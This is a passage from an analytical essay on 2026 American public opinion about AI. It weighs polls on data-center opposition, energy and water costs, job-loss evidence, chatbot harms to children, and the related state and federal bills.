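Some of the difference comes from whether people could avoid taking a side, as in the surveys that Roser compared. Only 2% took no side in Gallup's survey, compared with about a quarter in four of the others. But Annenberg found nearly twice as much opposition as Milltown even though similar shares took no side in both. Milltown recruited people from online panels and surveyed extra voters in five states with current projects. Its survey was also earlier, and Annenberg's own figure had risen by 12 points since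 the spring. The Gallup and Annenberg results are probably the most reliable, and both show a clear majority opposed.

In the Public First survey, data centers were the least popular of ten possible local projects. Support was 26%, compared with 35% for a power plant or other electrical infrastructure, 47% for a solar farm and 58% for new housing.

Opponents also organized. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, according to Fortune (2026). The groups were in 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

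Data Center Watch sells reports on the political risks to data center projects, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize those risks. Its totals also combine blocked projects with those that were only delayed. The increase did not continue in the second quarter, when opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

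That decline may not mean that opposition weakened, because many places began to act before anyone proposed a project (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). By August, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and in July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for up to a year.

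On November 3, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. Trapnell counted 21 of the 41 contests in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Five Ohio communities banned data centers outright, and four others, including Sunbury, banned only those above 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

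Not all 40 victories changed the law. Some measures were advisory, and in several places opponents won because voters rejected a question that favored data centers, which probably explains why Bonatesta counted only 27 approved measures. The places that voted were also not typical of the country, since measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people have already organized. But opposition extended well beyond those places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

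### The case that data centers stand in for AI

Most people who oppose data centers in polls are not fighting one near their home. Some observers therefore favor the proxy explanation, which holds that opposition to data centers mainly expresses a wider dislike of AI and technology companies. In this view, a data center combines AI, rich corporations and large construction projects, all of which people already distrust. Supporters of the explanation think that people who cite water or noise to pollsters would find another objection if a developer solved those problems. They also point out that residents often don't believe developers' promises about cooling systems, taxes and jobs.

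There is a precedent from 1965, when a committee of social scientists proposed that the US government combine records from its many agencies in a National Data Center. The plan caused an outcry, and the government never built it. The legal scholar Arthur R. Miller called such proposals a "lightning rod" for vague discontent about the computer revolution. People who had no way to vote against computers could still object to a single project with an ominous name.

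The precedent makes the proxy explanation plausible, but a central store of personal records would have been a real threat to privacy. The critics of 1965 may have been uneasy about computers and still been right about the project. Similarly, people who oppose a data center may dislike AI and still have good reason to expect it to be noisy.

The Milltown poll provides more direct evidence, as only 8% of those who opposed data centers said they knew of one near their home. Axios concluded that data centers had become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. But people often don't know about the data centers near them. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, according to Pew figures cited by Fortune (2026), while Fortune reports that 8% know for certain of one near their home. Opponents would therefore be no less likely than other Americans to know of one.

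People can also have practical reasons for opposing a data center without living near one. Most people have never lived beside a landfill but would still object to one being built next door. The poll shows that personal experience of data centers can't explain most of the opposition, but it doesn't show that people are really objecting to AI.

Differences in opposition by age offer some support for the proxy explanation. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 70% of adults under 30 were opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. If people were mainly defending their homes and neighborhoods, older Americans should be the most opposed, because they are more likely to own a home. Gallup, however, had found no meaningful difference by age in March.

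Researchers at the University of Virginia tested this explanation in an experiment that compared reactions to data centers with reactions to distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills (National Security Institute, *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). They concluded that people judge the other three by their pros and cons, but judge data centers by their opinion of the whole AI industry.

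An experiment like this has an advantage over asking people for their reasons, because people may not know why they object to something. But warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills differ from data centers in many ways unrelated to AI. For example, they are more familiar and had received less hostile news coverage that year. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to describe the same building, with the same noise and power use, and change only what its computers were for.

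### The case that people mean what they say

Masley argues that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves. The main evidence is an April 2026 Gallup survey in which opponents could give any reason they liked. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. According to Masley, between 14% and 27% mentioned AI. The range is wide because Gallup used two categories for AI, and a person could fall into both.

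Very few opponents wrote anything resembling a concern about AI safety, as Masley also notes. Masley worries about catastrophic risks from AI and admits it would be satisfying if the protesters secretly did too. But Masley also defends data centers in writing and acknowledges that it is convenient to attribute the opposition to mistaken beliefs about them.

Koyama and colleagues identified four groups of arguments against data centers on Reddit, where people post without a pollster's prompting. None of the groups was about AI itself, and the largest, at 43%, was about resource use. But their method partly favored this result. They told the language model that sorted the posts to count concern about water or electricity as opposition, so such posts were certain to be included in the analysis.

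Open-ended answers show which reasons come to mind first, but not every reason that matters to people. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) gave 1,000 people a list of things they might consider if a company proposed a data center in their community. The most common choices were higher energy or water prices (59%) and environmental damage (50%), but 44% chose job losses from AI or automation, and 37% chose AI changing society for the worse. In the University of Virginia's June survey, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five listed factors, including the development of AI, had influenced them.

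As with extinction, people express a concern more often when a pollster names it. The share of people for whom AI matters is probably between Gallup's 14% and Verasight's 44%, though the two surveys are not fully comparable because Gallup's figure covers only opponents and Verasight's covers everyone.

Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at almost the same rate, 64% of nonusers and 60% of frequent users. If this opposition mainly reflected dislike of AI, frequent users should have been much less opposed. The similar rates are some of the best evidence against the proxy explanation, because they don't depend on people understanding their own motives.

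Masley also points out that concern about AI has changed little since the release of ChatGPT, while support for data centers has collapsed. A sudden turn against AI therefore probably didn't cause the collapse. But a steady dislike of AI could still have contributed if people had no way to act on it until developers began proposing data centers in their towns.

Hostility to large technology companies seems a weaker explanation. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose Research, published by Climate Power (2026), 78% of respondents had a favorable view of Google and 76% of Amazon, and both companies build many data centers. Masley notes that Amazon's warehouses are also popular, although blocking them would hurt the company more directly. Companies best known for AI did worse. Slightly more respondents viewed OpenAI unfavorably than favorably, and three times as many viewed xAI unfavorably as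 favorably. But only about a third viewed each company unfavorably, far less than the share of Americans who oppose data centers.

The payments people would accept for their support also suggest that many have practical objections. In the University of Virginia survey, half of non-supporters said they would support a data center in return for a tax rebate of $10,000 or less. Someone who thought the data center would help to destroy humanity would have little reason to accept that. Another 22% would accept only payments above $1 million, and this group could include people with a moral objection to AI. The payments were hypothetical, though, and people may respond differently to a real offer from a company.

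Even if opposition to data centers were a proxy for opposition to AI, that would not mean most opponents were worried about extinction. Many of those who do have AI in mind are probably thinking about jobs or social change.

According to Masley, AI data centers are noticeably less popular than traditional ones in polls that ask about each separately, but traditional ones are still much less popular than other kinds of large buildings. Dislike of AI therefore seems to add to an objection that many people would have to any data center. However, some respondents may have liked AI data centers less because they knew that these tend to be larger.

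## What do energy, water and climate arguments do to the debate?

When pollsters ask opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words, the most common answer is the use of resources such as water and energy. Some of these complaints rest on good evidence, and others on figures that are badly wrong. The complaints may also make it harder for people to see AI as a threat to humanity, because they encourage people to think of it as a waste of electricity.

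### Why resource arguments spread easily

Energy and water arguments use familiar units, such as dollars on a bill, gallons from a reservoir or tons of carbon. A resident who hears that a data center will add $10 a month to the power bill can judge whether that matters without knowing how a language model works. The war with Iran also helped these arguments in 2026 by pushing up energy prices. Dana Fisher, who directs an environmental research center at American University, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the argument about energy prices "works really well across ideological lines".

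Officials already regulate power rates, water supplies and air pollution, so they have the authority to act on objections about any of these. New York's governor slowed data centers by pausing environmental permits, and a utility authority near Detroit slowed them by holding back water and sewer services. No American agency issues permits for training an AI model that might escape human control.

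Environmental campaigners have also long fought large construction projects. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) gives the example of the country singer Willie Nelson, who protested against the Keystone XL oil pipeline and fracking before opposing data centers.

Objecting to data centers on environmental grounds suggests an environmental remedy. In a survey described in Climate Power's *NEW POLLING*, voters opposed data centers powered by fossil fuels by 16 points but supported those powered by clean energy by 25 points. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and has an interest in that result, but a 41-point swing is large. A company could satisfy these voters by running a data center on solar power and still use it to train a more dangerous model.

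### What Americans believe about the environmental cost

*How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026.

| Effect of data centers on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
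| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

A quarter of the adults had never heard of data centers, so the 39% amounts to just over half of those who had. People who had heard a lot were more negative than people who had heard a little. For example, 67% of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may have turned people against data centers, or people who already disliked them may have read more about them.

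Concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown since 2025. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports a poll of 3,424 adults by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, conducted in July and published in September. In the poll, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%. The share who expected AI to do the environment more harm than good rose from 33% to 47%.

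*Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about three in ten were as concerned about the impact of meat production or air travel. For some people, though, data centers are as remote as extinction. Mary Fisher, a retired Republican in Jacksonville, Florida, had seen none go up in her neighborhood and told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that the subject "hasn't come across my desk".

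### One prompt, one household and one data center

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. The report, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the closest thing to an official count. AI alone used less than 4.7%, since most of the servers in those data centers did other work. The researchers expect data centers to use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. AI servers would then account for 55% of data center use, or about 6.5% of all US electricity, not counting the power used to cool them.

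These forecasts are uncertain. The laboratory's estimate for 2024 was at the low end of its earlier published range, and in 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected about a third less US data center demand for 2030. But both expect rapid growth.

A single prompt, however, uses very little electricity. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a simple text prompt typically takes less electricity than a television uses in the same time. If the television draws 100 watts and the answer takes ten seconds, that is less than 0.3 watt-hours. The table uses this figure, a household that consumes 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and a data center with a one-gigawatt grid connection. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half the capacity of their connections on average.

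| | Kilowatt-hours a year | Compared with one household |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple prompts a day | 5.5 | 1/1,800 |
| 50 demanding tasks a day | 5,500 | About half |
| One household | 10,000 | 1 |
| One large data center | 4.4 billion | 440,000 |

About 800 million people would each have to send 50 simple prompts a day to use as much electricity as the data center. So one person who gives up chatbots saves almost no energy. Masley compares it to stopping the microwave a few seconds early to help the climate.

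That reassurance is weaker for newer uses of AI. The IEA says that generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple prompt. The table's second row assumes a thousand times as much. Someone who gives AI agents 50 such tasks a day could use half as much electricity on them as a household uses in total. The energy needed for any given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep finding more demanding tasks.

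### Household bills

Data centers can lower or raise their neighbors' electricity prices. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. It must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing equipment can handle the extra demand, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new equipment to serve the data center, the charge rises to 12 cents.

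The first outcome may have been more common until 2024. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. To isolate the effect of data centers, they used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers tend to follow the cables, but the 1947 planners could not have been reacting to today's electricity prices.

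The link between old highway plans and new data centers is fairly weak, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and simpler comparisons between states show almost no effect. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities help fund. The study is good evidence that data centers did not raise average household prices over that decade, and weaker evidence that they lowered them. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, prices rose about as much as the national average.

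Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse the effect, and this seems to have happened on the country's largest grid. PJM, which manages that grid in 13 states, pays power plants for promising to be available when demand peaks. According to an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, reported by Utility Dive (2026), existing and expected data centers raised these payments enough to add $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale power prices in the first part of 2026. For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, this comes to about $105 a year if its utility passes on the full amount. The estimate leaves out any effect on the price of the energy itself, so the true cost is probably higher.

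The pressure on PJM is likely to grow. New Jersey's utility regulator reports that PJM expects summer peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, largely because of data centers, while obstacles outside the market slow power plant construction (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026, *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*).

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 announced data center projects in Texas. In one representative case, serving them raised household electricity costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants near the data centers, and rose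 to 1.87 cents when data centers did not share the cost of transmission. But developers never build many of the projects they announce, so the actual increase may be smaller.

News coverage has gone beyond this evidence. A Bloomberg headline from May, *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), suggested that households in the PJM region were paying 76% more. It was the wholesale cost of power that rose 76%, from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Households also pay for local power lines and other services, so a 76% rise in wholesale cost raises their bills by a much smaller percentage.

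The headline also overstated AI's role. Wholesale costs in the first half of 2026 were about $38 per megawatt-hour higher than a year earlier, according to figures from Monitoring Analytics (2026), the market monitor. The monitor traced $10.48 of that increase, about a quarter, to data centers. Data centers probably caused some of the rest by raising demand for energy, but weather and fuel prices also affect energy costs.

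Average national power prices were rising before the AI boom. They rose 21% in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Heatmap, as utilities repaired an aging grid and, in the West, paid for wildfire protection. Respondents to Heatmap's own poll still blamed new data centers more than anything else. By contrast, in a March survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 64% of people whose home energy costs had risen called utilities' desire for more money a major reason, and 43% said the same of data centers, according to Particle.news' *Most Americans See Utility Profits Behind Rising Home Energy Bills*.

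### Water

Masley lists the claim that each AI prompt uses a bottle of water as a common myth. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so cooling for a 0.3 watt-hour prompt takes less than half a milliliter, about a thousandth of a half-liter bottle. Power plants evaporate only another milliliter or two to generate the electricity. However, a demanding task that uses a thousand times as much energy could consume a bottle.

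The same calculation gives an upper limit on data centers' water use nationwide. If US data centers had removed all their heat in 2024 by evaporating water, they would have used about 200 million gallons a day. Americans take roughly 300 billion gallons a day from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so the data centers' share would have been less than a tenth of one percent. This comparison slightly understates data centers' share because farms and factories return some of the water they take, but the share is small either way.

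Data centers' water use can matter much more to a single town than to the country as a whole. The large data center in the table would evaporate up to 4.7 million gallons a day, about as much as 58,000 people use at home. Residents of a dry area that depends on one aquifer or reservoir have good reason to ask where this water will come from, especially since cooling needs peak in hot weather, when supplies are often lowest. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, described data centers' water use to Ramakrishnan and Sanders as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive".

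Operators can cut water use with sealed cooling systems, although these often need more electricity. The chipmaker Nvidia says a new design will greatly reduce both water and electricity use, according to Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but a town can limit water use in a permit and leave the operator to find a way to comply.

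Reports of local harm can also mislead. Masley describes a widely shared headline that gave readers the impression that a data center's daily water use had dried up its neighbors' taps. The article was about the effects of construction. The neighbors' complaint is serious whatever the cause, but stricter rules on cooling would not have helped them.

### Carbon

Scholars repeat wrong figures too. A study of Reddit posts by Koyama and colleagues cites a projection that data centers would produce 3.2% of the world's carbon emissions in 2025 and 14% by 2040. The IEA expects data center emissions to double to around 350 million metric tons of carbon dioxide by 2035, which implies about 175 million now. Burning fossil fuels releases about 38 billion tons a year, so the correct share is closer to 0.5%, about a seventh of the projected 3.2%.

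Air travel produces about five times as much carbon dioxide as data centers, and livestock's share of greenhouse gas emissions is larger still, yet Americans are much more concerned about AI's impact. Their concern makes more sense as a judgment about growth, since data center emissions are rising quickly. It also makes sense for people who live near the gas-fired power plants that some developers are building on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, because those plants pollute the local air.

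### Does calling AI wasteful make it seem harmless?

Masley suspects that the environmental arguments make people less likely to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics of AI have long disagreed about whether it is dangerous because it is so capable or because it is much less capable than its makers claim. People who fear extinction take the first view. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Timnit Gebru co-wrote, is an influential statement of the second. It objected to the environmental impact of language models and also argued that they string words together without understanding them.

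Masley argues that the environmental objection leads people toward the second view. It is hard to believe both that a prompt wastes a shocking amount of energy and that it uses a remarkably powerful machine. People who have condemned AI as a waste may also be embarrassed to admit that it is useful. Masley kept meeting people who had never really tried a chatbot, almost always for environmental reasons. They never saw how quickly the models improved, which Masley considers the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously.

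This is speculation, as Masley admits, and it comes from someone who regularly defends data centers against environmental criticism. Using a lot of energy doesn't necessarily make a technology seem weak. The factories that enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs used enormous amounts of electricity, and people don't take this as evidence that the bombs were harmless. Someone who learns that one data center uses as much electricity as a city might conclude that the machines inside are powerful. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who already think AI is useless will regard any electricity it uses as wasted.

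Tsui and Martin (2026), in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance*, take a more hopeful view of environmental objections. They argue that higher bills, noise and pollution bring people into the debate, and that some then ask what the data centers are for. Their example is Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, which opposed a data center that would support nuclear research at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They see moral and "even existential" concerns in that decision. But the case involved nuclear weapons research, which people feared long before AI, so it doesn't show that complaints about water can grow into fear of losing control of AI. Masley partly agrees, and says the backlash, at its best, is a good opportunity to get more people thinking seriously about AI.

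Polls suggest that, at least among large groups, those more worried about AI's environmental impact are also more worried about extinction. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the environmental argument strongly discouraged belief in catastrophic risk. In the July AP-NORC survey, about two-thirds of Democrats, half of independents and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact. Democrats were also the most concerned about extinction, and Republicans the least, in an October Ipsos poll. Young adults were the age group most concerned about the environment, and 18- to 24-year-olds ranked extinction higher than most other groups did in message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

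Many individuals must also hold both concerns. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and more than half said the same about limiting environmental harm, so at least three in ten must have said both.

The polls don't show that one concern leads to the other. Democrats may be more worried about AI in general, and someone can want the government to keep AI under control without expecting a catastrophe. A small version of Masley's effect could also exist within each group without showing up in these comparisons. Still, the polls are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally have to choose between seeing AI as wasteful and seeing it as dangerous.

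Two people who spoke to Ramakrishnan and Sanders both worried about the resources data centers use, but their other beliefs differed. Eriech Tapia, a Republican in Virginia, worried about electricity use but thought the centers' computing power could help the United States compete with other countries. Gedeon Kebede, a Democrat studying computer science in Ohio, objected to their water use and said many people felt that AI was "very much a bubble". Kebede comes closer to the combination Masley describes, but he still felt pressure to use AI to compete for jobs.

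An experiment could settle the question better than polls. Researchers would give some people articles about AI's use of water and electricity, give others nothing to read, and then ask both groups how capable they expect AI to become and how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi ran similar experiments, but their headlines about present harms covered problems such as bias and misinformation, which make AI look unreliable rather than wasteful.

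## Why do jobs and children draw more political attention?

Job losses and harms to children have identifiable victims, organizations that exist to defend those victims, and committees and laws that already deal with these problems. Extinction risk has much less of this. When US governors met in Washington in February 2026, most told VandeHei and Allen that voters feared AI's effect on children and jobs, even though a town can't vote on layoffs or on what a chatbot tells a teenager, as it can on a data center. About as many Americans are concerned about human survival as expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (71%), so greater worry does not explain the difference in attention.

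### What people expect AI to do to jobs

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs was up from 64% in 2024, and it rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a faster rise in the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

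People in other countries are worried too, but the United States was the third most pessimistic in a Pew survey covered in TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

Americans tend to expect AI to help the economy as a whole but not to create jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an online survey of more than 7,300 adults in October. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 30 points on whether it would create jobs. People who expect growth without new jobs presumably think most of the money will go to others.

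Workers are much less pessimistic about their own jobs, according to two Gallup surveys, one of them reported in Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026). Fewer still have lost a job to AI, according to a poll of 1,250 employed adults reported in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

| Belief or experience | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
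| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% of adults | McClain and Park |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (a worry) | 27% of workers | Saad |
| My job is very likely to disappear within five years | 3–4% of workers | Gallup |
| I have lost a job to AI since 2023 | About 3% of workers | Fortune |

The 27% is up seven points in a year. The poll behind the 3% covered only employed people, so it leaves out anyone who lost a job and has not found another. In the same poll, 6% had moved into jobs that AI created and 9% had received promotions linked to AI.

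Even if AI takes the jobs of only a few workers, many people can have a friend or relative who lost one. If 3% of workers have lost a job to AI, someone who knows ten workers has about a 26% chance of knowing at least one of them. Berkowitz cites an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had, which is close to this estimate.

### How many jobs AI has taken

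By December 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

The most widely quoted figures on layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts job cuts announced in November at 75,321, the most for that month since 2022. Employers attributed 28% of these to AI. But they announced 41% fewer cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

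They attributed 142,393 of the cuts in those 11 months to AI, 160% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That is about a fifth of all announced cuts, but fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

These figures count announcements, and a company can announce cuts years before it makes them. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, in order to look efficient to investors. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* calls this "AI washing". The monthly totals also vary too much to be explained by improvements in AI alone. Employers attributed 16 times as many cuts to AI in November as in October.

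Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. In the poll, 3% of workers said they had lost a job to AI. Across all American workers, that would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Employers don't always announce layoffs or give the real reason, and workers may wrongly blame AI. The poll's 3% also represents only about 38 people.

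Payroll records provide better evidence. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They compared young workers in jobs that AI could affect heavily, such as software engineering and customer service, with young workers in less exposed jobs. In the paper's August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed jobs.

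The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they laid them off. It was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job loss across the economy. They don't regard their results as proof that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI.

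Other researchers have not found such an effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees. Unemployment in this group did not rise significantly in summer 2026 compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one did not change this result. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

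Both sets of findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job may work in a shop instead, so employment in programming can fall without unemployment rising. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start certain careers, but it has not put large numbers of people out of work.

### Executives' forecasts

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Among economists, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the forecast in explaining why they did their study, and Fairlie and Wu contrast it with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman of OpenAI has acknowledged that AI has so far displaced fewer workers than he expected.

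In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting fewer job opportunities rose 14 percentage points between the month before Amodei's forecast and the following March. The forecast may have contributed, but AI also improved greatly during that year. News coverage tends to amplify such predictions. *AI & Jobs*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity, reviews 28 of the studies that news articles cite most often and argues that the direst predictions get the most attention. Thirteen of the 28 find that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses.

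The executives' warnings about jobs are easier to use in politics than their warnings about extinction. Amodei's jobs forecast has a number, a deadline and a group of victims, while the one-sentence statement on extinction that he and Altman signed in 2023 includes no probability and no date. The forecast is specific enough for a student to take into account when choosing a degree. According to Mills, some young union members in Michigan feared they would spend years learning a trade and go into debt, only for AI to take the work.

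People also have a reason to believe Amodei's forecast even if they distrust him. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. But workers don't need to trust Amodei to see that employers would like to save on wages. Platformer points out that executives are usually more excited about AI than their employees, and asks whether they would be if they didn't expect it to cut labor costs.

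### Unions on both sides

Unions have members, lawyers and contracts, so they can act on a threat to jobs without waiting for a new movement to form. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won rules that bar studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

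Data centers are increasingly dividing the labor movement by setting manual workers against office workers, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. An electrician can earn good wages building a data center, but an office worker gains nothing from its construction and may later compete with the AI systems it runs. So a union federation that represents both can't easily oppose data centers, even if most of its members fear AI.

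Jacobin, a socialist magazine, argues that the two sides could cooperate. AI companies need construction workers, and public opposition makes the companies more eager for allies, so construction unions could demand job protection and a share of the profits for other workers. This could work only while construction lasts, because a finished data center needs few employees. In focus groups that Mills describes, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

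### Chatbots and children

VandeHei and Allen call fear for children the most politically potent part of the backlash against AI. They cite polling by the Republican firm Fabrizio Ward in which 90% of women aged 50 and over were concerned about the lack of national AI standards to protect children, and 70% were very concerned. Few people would tell a pollster that they don't care about protecting children, so the 90% may exaggerate how much these women think about AI. But the poll shows that politicians risk little by raising the subject.

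The main target is the companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for stricter rules, argues in its guide for candidates, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, that companies deliberately make chatbots flattering and human-like to keep people using them. The guide names two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

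Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, in October 2024, and Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In September 2025, parents described their children's deaths to a US Senate subcommittee. Character.AI and Google, which had also faced claims, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families.

Parents can do this because a particular child has already been harmed while using a particular product. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the event Mills covered that liability law could address some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for existential risk. Courts normally award damages after the harm, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

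Lawmakers have responded quickly to concerns about child safety. A California law of October 2025 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who mention suicide, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Families can sue companies that violate it. Two months later, President Trump issued an executive order directing officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. The order did not exempt laws on lost jobs or catastrophic risk.

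School districts can act without waiting for Congress or a state legislature. In September 2026, the country's two largest districts restricted students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Like a town council that refuses a data center, a school board can keep AI out of its schools, but it can't affect how companies build the models.

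### Bills on children, jobs and catastrophic risk

The number of bills on a subject is a poor measure of how seriously legislators take it. Most bills never come to a vote, and a single bill on AI testing could cover both child safety and catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced bills on jobs, child safety and catastrophic risk, all with Democratic co-sponsors.

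| Introduced | Subject | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Developers must submit advanced AI systems to federal testing, including for loss of control |
| October 2025 | Children | Companies may not offer AI companions to minors |
| November 2025 | Jobs | Large employers must report layoffs caused by AI |

The jobs bill is the most modest because it would only collect information, while the catastrophic risk bill would require companies to act before they release a product.

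Within a few weeks, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, acted on bills about catastrophic risk, children and jobs. He signed the law on companion chatbots and another requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, and one that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Popular concern about children and jobs did not guarantee a new law, while a law on catastrophic risk passed despite the subject's low profile in election campaigns.

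### Attention without a plan for jobs

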